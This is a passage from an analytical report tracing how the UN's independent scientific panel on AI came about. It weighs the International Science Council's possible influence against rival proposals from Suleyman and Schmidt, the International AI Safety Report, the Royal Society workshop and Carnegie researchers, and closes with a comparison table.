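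Complete separation from governments might have its own drawbacks. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The panel has avoided the line-by-line government approval used by the IPCC, which may make its conclusions easier for governments to ignore.

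### The ISC since 2024

The Assembly gave science organisations no formal role in the panel. Candidates applied through the open call, and the Assembly singled out only member states' nominations for consideration, whereas the IPCC also takes nominations from observer organisations. The panel may informally consult outside experts, who could include people from the ISC.

The ISC could have tried to change this in February 2025, when the UN took written submissions on the terms of reference. The UN received one from the AI Policy Lab, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). There is no sign that the ISC sent a submission or nominated anyone to the panel, though it may have done either without publicising it. Some of the panel's 40 members probably have ties to the academies and unions that belong to the ISC, as senior researchers often do,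 but they serve as individuals.

The International Science Council (ISC) did work on other UN activities related to AI. In November 2024, it sought experts on five subjects, including AI verification, for the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. It also held a 45-minute session on science and AI with its data committee, CODATA, in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the second day of the Global Dialogue. ITU's *Science in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the session, which was not part of the panel's work.

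In 2023 the ISC consulted Bengio, who now co-chairs the panel, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who now coordinates its secretariat as the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. The ISC approached both men because they were already prominent in the field, which is most likely also why they have these roles.

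## Who else was asking for a scientific panel

Before the Advisory Body published its interim report, several groups had proposed an international panel on AI or on new technology in general. One of the people behind these proposals sat on the Advisory Body. The ISC knew some of the others, and its president had turned down a request for the ISC to assess AI.

### A panel for the G20

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change* urged the G20 group of large economies to start an international study of rapid technological change. Martin Rees, Shivaji Sondhi and K. VijayRaghavan published the article in the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, while India held the G20 presidency. Rees is a former president of the Royal Society, Sondhi is a physicist at Oxford, and VijayRaghavan was the Indian government's principal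 scientific adviser.

*Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (Hindustan Times, 2026) returned to the idea. The proposed panel was to cover biology as well as AI, because advances in both were leaving the laboratory and becoming powerful forces in human affairs. According to an excerpt on the website Telecomlive, the major economic and scientific powers needed a shared understanding of what was happening before they could act effectively. The Advisory Body later made a similar argument for its own panel.

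The International Science Council (ISC) thanked all three men in the acknowledgements of its 2023 paper, ahead of everyone else it named there. It thanked them again in its April 2024 guide, which also cited their article. The ISC therefore knew the three men and their proposal for an international panel, but did not endorse the proposal in either paper.

Scientists had also asked the ISC itself to become an independent assessor of AI. In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, given at the guide's launch in Paris, Gluckman said that "leading scientists" had approached him with the idea eighteen months earlier. He found it "superficially appealing", but after discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels he and his colleagues concluded that it was "impractical". He did not name the scientists. Rees and his co-authors are obvious candidates, although eighteen months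 before the launch would be autumn 2022, before their article.

The speech suggests that the idea of an assessment came to the ISC from outside. Gluckman may then have helped to spread it, since he discussed it with policy-makers in several cities, including New York, where the UN has its headquarters. But he was coming to think that an assessment wouldn't work, at least for the ISC.

### Proposals from AI researchers and companies

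In July 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The commission would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. They compared it to the IPCC and the equivalent body on biodiversity, but warned that it would struggle because there was so little research on advanced AI to review.

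Not everyone who advised the UN wanted a panel. Before Guterres formed the Advisory Body, Gill's office invited papers on the international governance of AI, due by 30 September 2023. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, convened by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, submitted its *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) on the last day. The group wanted the UN to begin by reviewing what existing organisations could do, and said that anyone proposing a new institution should be able to explain which gap it would fill. Two of the 17 signatories, Alondra Nelson and Jaan Tallinn, joined the Advisory Body a month later.

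The most detailed early plan came from people in the AI industry. On 19 October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* in the Financial Times. They wanted an expert-led body that would regularly evaluate the state of AI and make evidence-based predictions for governments. According to Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*, the body would gather existing research and, like the IPCC, do none of its own.

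Eight days later they set out the design with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) limited the panel to safety and security and left other subjects to other forums. The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be willing to share detailed information. The Advisory Body's panel has no comparable arrangement. But governments might have been wary of a plan for assessing AI companies that the heads of AI companies had helped to write.

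Bremmer was also a member of the Advisory Body, which Guterres had convened the day before. He later wrote *What Global AI Governance Must Do* with its co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika, and another member, Marietje Schaake. So a co-author of a plan for an IPCC-style panel on AI was among the people who proposed IPCC-style assessments eight weeks later. Nobody has published what he argued in their meetings, and the members wanted a panel that covered much more than safety. But he had a far better chance to propose the idea than anyone at the ISC is known to have had.

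The idea was also circulating within the UN system. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a United Nations University paper, includes IPCC-style assessments among the many ideas that companies and academics had published "in recent months".

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments started their own assessment seven weeks before the advisory body's interim report came out. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the state of the science. A team led by Yoshua Bengio presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024 and published the full International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

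*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the process worked. A varied group of writers summarised research, mainly academic, on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses, and how well people can test it and reduce those risks. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record their disagreements. Bengio, as chair, had full editorial control.

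This made the report quick to produce, but it covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, leaving out systems such as facial recognition that already affect many people. Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the interim version was too negative. The few dozen countries involved were mostly rich, and the writers could not use confidential company data.

The Advisory Body's members had a recent example of an AI assessment and good reasons to want a broader one. They did not need the ISC to tell them that scientists could carry out such an assessment.

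### The Royal Society workshop

On 28 February 2024, the Advisory Body held a workshop in London with the Royal Society and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. Wendy Hall, an Advisory Body member, chaired it, and Gill gave the opening remarks. Participants discussed four of the interim report's seven functions, including regular assessment. Royal Society staff wrote a summary that did not attribute views to anyone and submitted it to the Advisory Body as feedback.

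The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024) records doubts about the IPCC as a model for an AI panel. The evidence and indicators on climate change are relatively stable, whereas AI keeps changing. The UN might do better to bring national AI safety institutes together, promote research and share good practice. A panel that only collated existing findings would also tend to react to events rather than lead. One that always sought agreement could limit the UN's ability to think ahead, so there should be room for a range of views.

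According to the summary, an assessment would also need companies to help by providing information. Unlike companies in international aviation, AI companies can sell their products without sharing any information, so they would need clear incentives to take part.

Hema Sridhar, a co-author of the International Science Council (ISC) framework, attended the workshop for the ISC. Gill and four Advisory Body members (Hall, Virginia Dignum, Paolo Benanti and Petri Myllymäki) were also there, and the subject was regular assessment. This is the most direct contact on record between the ISC and the Advisory Body. The Royal Society thanked Sridhar and the other participants for contributing to its summary, which makes the summary another submission to the Advisory Body with a link to the ISC, besides the CODES feedback. Sondhi, who co-wrote the G20 proposal, also attended.

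If Sridhar influenced the summary, she probably did so in support of the checklist. One passage calls for a "robust ontological framework" to deal with the many aspects of AI and its risks. The ISC had used the same uncommon word four months earlier, in the phrase "ontological gap", though another participant could have raised the point. Nothing in the summary suggests that she, or anyone else, pressed for a UN scientific panel. The Advisory Body recommended one despite the doubts it had heard.

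### Responses to the interim report

Written responses to the interim report were also mixed. Four responses are too few to measure opinion, but they show that people who agreed on the need for better evidence could want quite different institutions.

In its comments, the OECD neither supported nor opposed a panel, but it offered its existing work. It suggested extending its database of AI policies, which covers 70 jurisdictions, to the remaining UN members so that governments would have less new information to supply. It also wanted the UN's search for emerging risks to complement the International AI Safety Report, which it considered a credible way to perform some of the functions the Advisory Body had proposed. The OECD later claimed that its input "contributed to the finalisation of the report".

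The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a network of 300 scientists from 60 countries, thought it was already doing the job of a scientific panel on AI. IPIE's *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024) describes the organisation as "fulfilling the report's stated need for an IPCC-like body" and stresses its financial independence from national governments. IPIE mainly asked for audits of AI systems. It had the advantage of already existing, but it specialises in the information environment, only part of what the Advisory Body wanted to assess.

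Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed a UN AI Observatory in its response. The observatory would host a yearly conference on the science of testing AI, pass information between national safety institutes and track incidents. Unlike the IPCC, it would help researchers improve the evidence.

In *APC's feedback to the interim report of the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the Association for Progressive Communications (2024), which campaigns for human rights in digital technology, was wary of creating any new UN organ. It feared more bureaucracy and a shortage of money, and thought existing bodies might take on some of the work. It did not discuss a scientific panel, but it wanted human rights to be central to any assessment and wanted developers to halt work that exceeded a set level of risk.

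### Carnegie's case for two reports

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss the future of scientific assessments of AI. Pouget and colleagues drew on the meeting to argue that the world needed two reports, because the qualities of a good assessment conflict with each other. Governments are more likely to accept a report that they helped write and that covers their concerns. But their involvement slows the work and invites political bargaining. A small group of independent scientists can keep up with advanced AI more easily, though governments may feel free to ignore them.

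They suggested that the UN produce a broad report on AI's benefits and risks over several years, with member states closely involved, as in the IPCC. Another organisation would publish an independent report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The two could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither should have to wait for the other. If the world could have only one, they thought a UN report was probably the best option.

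They considered three hosts for the independent report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the ISC. Only the ISC received two "strong" ratings, for independence and for including the whole world. It was less burdened by geopolitics than a group of governments. But it often raises money project by project, had only recently expanded its work on AI, and might lack the standing to get information from companies. They rated its competence for the job "uncertain".

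Gluckman had called a similar role impractical four months earlier. The doubts about funding and access to companies make his judgement easy to understand. Pouget and colleagues do not mention that the ISC had considered the role and declined it, although the ISC had consulted one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on its framework.

Their paper came out on 27 August 2024, four days before the Advisory Body's deadline, so it probably had little effect on the recommendation. The UN later combined the broad subject of one report with the yearly schedule of the other in a single panel.

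### Comparing the proposals

The table compares five features of Recommendation 1 with the ISC's positions and three alternatives. "Absent" means the authors did not ask for the feature, and "opposed" means they chose something incompatible with it.

| Feature of Recommendation 1 | International Science Council | Suleyman and colleagues | International AI Safety Report, as commissioned in 2023 | Pouget and colleagues |
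|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN auspices** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Shared for one report, opposed for the other |
| **Regular reports** | Absent | Shared | Absent (one-year mandate) | Shared |
| **Many disciplines** | Shared | Absent | Shared in part (AI and related fields) | Absent |
| **Independence from industry** | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| **Benefits as well as risks** | Shared | Opposed | Opposed | Shared for one report, opposed for the other |

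So many proposals called for a panel independent of industry that asking for one is not a sign of the ISC's influence. Even the heads of AI companies promised that their panel would be free of commercial bias. Nearly as many proposals called for regular reports, which the ISC did not ask for.

The ISC's proposal most closely matches the Advisory Body's in combining many disciplines with attention to both benefits and risks. Neither Suleyman and colleagues nor the founders of the International AI Safety Report adopted this combination. But a UN body would have had reason to choose it anyway, because many member states worry more about missing out on AI than about the dangers of the most advanced systems, and the Advisory Body's own members came from many fields. A more unusual shared detail, such as a right for science organisations to nominate the panel's members, would be better evidence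 of the ISC's influence, but the Advisory Body did not propose such a right.
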